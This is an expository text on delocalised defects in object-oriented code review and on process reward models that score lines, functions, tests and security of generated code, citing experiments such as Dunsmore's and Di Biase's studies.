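Object-oriented programs group data and the functions that use it, called methods, into classes. Understanding one method often means reading several other classes. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood found in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation* (2000) that many hard-to-find defects were "delocalised", meaning that a reader had to gather information from across the software to recognise them.

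*Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes the experiment in detail. The 41 third-year students in the final results had already written a library system in Java. They then had up to two hours to inspect about 200 lines of new code for reserving videos, with no checklist or set reading method. The code had two versions, each with ten defects, and students found an average of 6.3 in one and 6.7 in the other.

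Nine of the 20 defects required information from outside the 200 lines, and students had more trouble with these:

| Information needed | More than half the students found it | Half or fewer found it |
|---|---|---|
| Within the 200 lines | 9 defects | 2 defects |
| Outside the 200 lines | 3 defects | 6 defects |

The three easier defects in the bottom row either conflicted with what the students knew about libraries or could be guessed. Nobody found the defect in which a loop deleted items from the list it was going through. The table counts this defect twice because both versions included it.

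One of the defects was in a method that deletes old reservations. It should have compared today's date with the date of each reservation, but it passed the whole reservation to the comparison. Java accepted this because the comparison method takes any kind of object. To see the mistake, a student had to combine information from three classes: what the list returned, what the comparison needed and how to get a date from a reservation. Half of the 18 students with this version found the defect.

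The mistake is a missing call on a single line. A checker could give that line a verdict if it could also read the other classes. So the experiment shows that the evidence for a verdict can be scattered, but not that the unit being judged must be scattered too. The hotel program is stronger evidence for a scattered unit, because lines 2, 4, 6 and 9 are each reasonable on their own and the programmer could fix the bill in more than one place.

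Most students seemed to read the code from top to bottom. Only six of 18 noticed a misplaced method call, and five of those six found it much later than its position would suggest, because they first had to understand a method further down.

Dunsmore also surveyed 13 software professionals, and 12 said that defects caused problems when the necessary information was spread over several classes. None said this about defects whose information was all in one method. The survey was small, and the experiment used students and did not count false alarms. But their results agree, and any checker reading one method at a time would probably miss some of the hard defects in the experiment.

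### Splitting a change by purpose

Programmers usually review changes rather than whole programs, and one change may serve several purposes. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase and colleagues, 2019) tested whether splitting such a change helps. In the study, 28 people, from master's students to professional developers, reviewed about 100 changed lines across seven files of a Java game. The change gave an enemy new behaviour and also moved a method shared by all the enemies into their parent class.

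Half the reviewers received everything as one change, and the others received the two parts separately. Both groups had the same code with the same three planted defects, and could look at the rest of the program. Only the division differed, so this is close to a fair test, which is rare for proofs and factual claims. The division followed the purpose of the code, so one part could include lines from several files.

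| Result for 14 reviewers | One change | Two changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 831 seconds | 759 seconds | 0.66 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the split had no effect. Only the p-value for false alarms is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Splitting the change therefore did not help reviewers find more defects, but their reports of defects were more often right. In the table, 77% of reports were right in the group with one change and 94% in the group with two.

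This may be because reviewers with the combined change tended to look at less of the surrounding code before commenting, as recordings of their screens showed. One of them objected that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too.

The result is still fragile because there were only seven false alarms in total, the lead researcher classified the comments, and the team tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect on the number of defects found. Di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students did better on review tasks, in about the same time, when the changes were separate. Barkallah and colleagues saw a similar pattern with proofs, where checking modules separately reduced false alarms but found about as many errors.

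### Rewards for lines, functions and test runs

Early process rewards for code scored single lines. In 2024, Dai and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) to score each line of unfinished code, then used the scores as rewards to train a model that writes code. Unlike ordinary tests, these scores give the model some feedback even when its finished program fails.

Labelling every line by hand would take a lot of work, so *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) labels them automatically. According to *RM-RF* (2026), the method alters lines of a program and compiles the result to see which versions work. The errors made this way overlapped substantially with the original model's own, so they may be more realistic than many planted errors. However, compiling can't reveal every mistake, such as the one in the hotel program, where every line is legal code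 but the bill is wrong.

More recent systems score each function. In *FunPRM*, Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to write the main function first, avoid nesting functions, and begin each function with a description of what it does. *DreamPRM-Code* (2025) uses the same kind of prompt. In its example, the first of a solution's three steps is a main function that uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths. A PRM can then reject a bad approach before the model has written the details.

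In the hotel program, this order would put `book` first. Nothing written by then would show whether `days` counts days or nights, so the checker would have no basis for marking `book` wrong. When the model wrote `days` and described it as counting both dates, a PRM that read everything so far could detect the conflict with `cost(length)`. It would then give the low score to `days`, although that function does what its description says.

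Some systems run the code to help judge a step. *CodeTool* (2025) has a model write code that calls outside tools, one step at a time, and chooses each step from several candidates. One reward depends on whether the code is correct and can run. Another estimates whether the step will help finish the task, so code that runs correctly can still get a poor total score if it calls the wrong tool or one it doesn't need.

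Running code doesn't determine how large a step should be. *RM-RF* describes a method that tries alternative programs, measures how they run and has the model criticise them. The paper reports that this method improved correctness by 26.9%. It also describes μCode, which treats writing the whole program as a single step and did significantly better than earlier methods that rewarded several levels of the work.

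#### Writing the test

If a function's verdict comes from tests, the checker also needs good tests. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*, trained models to write them. A test consists of an input x and an expected output y, and it must satisfy two conditions:

correct program(x) = y

faulty program(x) ≠ correct program(x)

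For the hotel program, the dates 3 and 5 June satisfy the second condition, since the faulty program returns £300 and the correct one returns £200. The test also has to use £200 as the expected result, because the faulty program would pass a test that expected £300.

The steps here are parts of the model's reasoning, not of the program. The model analyses the bug, designs an input and predicts the output. To label each step, Gan and colleagues sampled eight continuations from it and ran the resulting tests. They labelled a step good if the success rate after it was at least 90% of the rate before it. They also had a language model judge every step, and kept only reasoning where the two methods agreed on every step. In training, the step scores counted only when the finished test met both conditions, to stop the model from earning rewards for steps that merely looked good.

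On one set of programming problems, their 7-billion-parameter model predicted the right output for 87.4% of its tests, but only 41.2% of its inputs exposed the bug. It did both 28.8% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the best earlier method. These models are small, and the leading ones would probably do much better. But the gap shows that passing tests can be weak evidence, since a correct test can still miss the bug.

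#### Security

A security flaw can also depend on code in several places, for example when one function accepts text from a user and another runs it as a command. *SecCodePRM* (2026) gives each step a safety score based on all the code so far. Its training labels come from human experts or from static analysis tools, which examine code without running it. To judge a whole program, it combines the step scores and gives more weight to the riskiest steps, which makes sense because one serious flaw can outweigh many safe lines. The score can fall at the line that runs the command, even if the best repair is to check the text where it enters the program.

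### Does cutting at lines punish unfinished code?

In their survey of PRMs, Zheng and colleagues argue that lines are a poor unit for code because code is nested. A line may open a loop that ends ten lines later, so a checker that stops after each line may reject valid code just because it is incomplete. They think scoring whole functions gives the model too little feedback.

The argument is plausible, but the survey cites no experiment for it. It also describes the line-level training by Dai and colleagues as a success, which suggests that line scores can be useful even if some penalties are unfair. The code results from *AdaptiveStep* don't settle the matter either, because they don't isolate the effect of the boundaries.

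Whether unfinished code gets a bad score also depends on what the score measures. Suppose a model has written only `for night in stay:`, which starts a loop. A checker that judges this as a complete program will reject it. A checker that estimates the chance of a correct finished program need not penalize it, because the next line can complete the loop. Labels from sampled continuations measure that chance, and *SecCodePRM* was designed specifically to work on partial code. The objection is therefore strongest against checkers that need complete code, such as compilers.

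Researchers could test this directly by taking programs known to be correct, cutting each one off after every line and again after every complete block, and counting how often the same checker rejects the unfinished code. If it rejected many more of the pieces that end inside a block, the objection would have good support.
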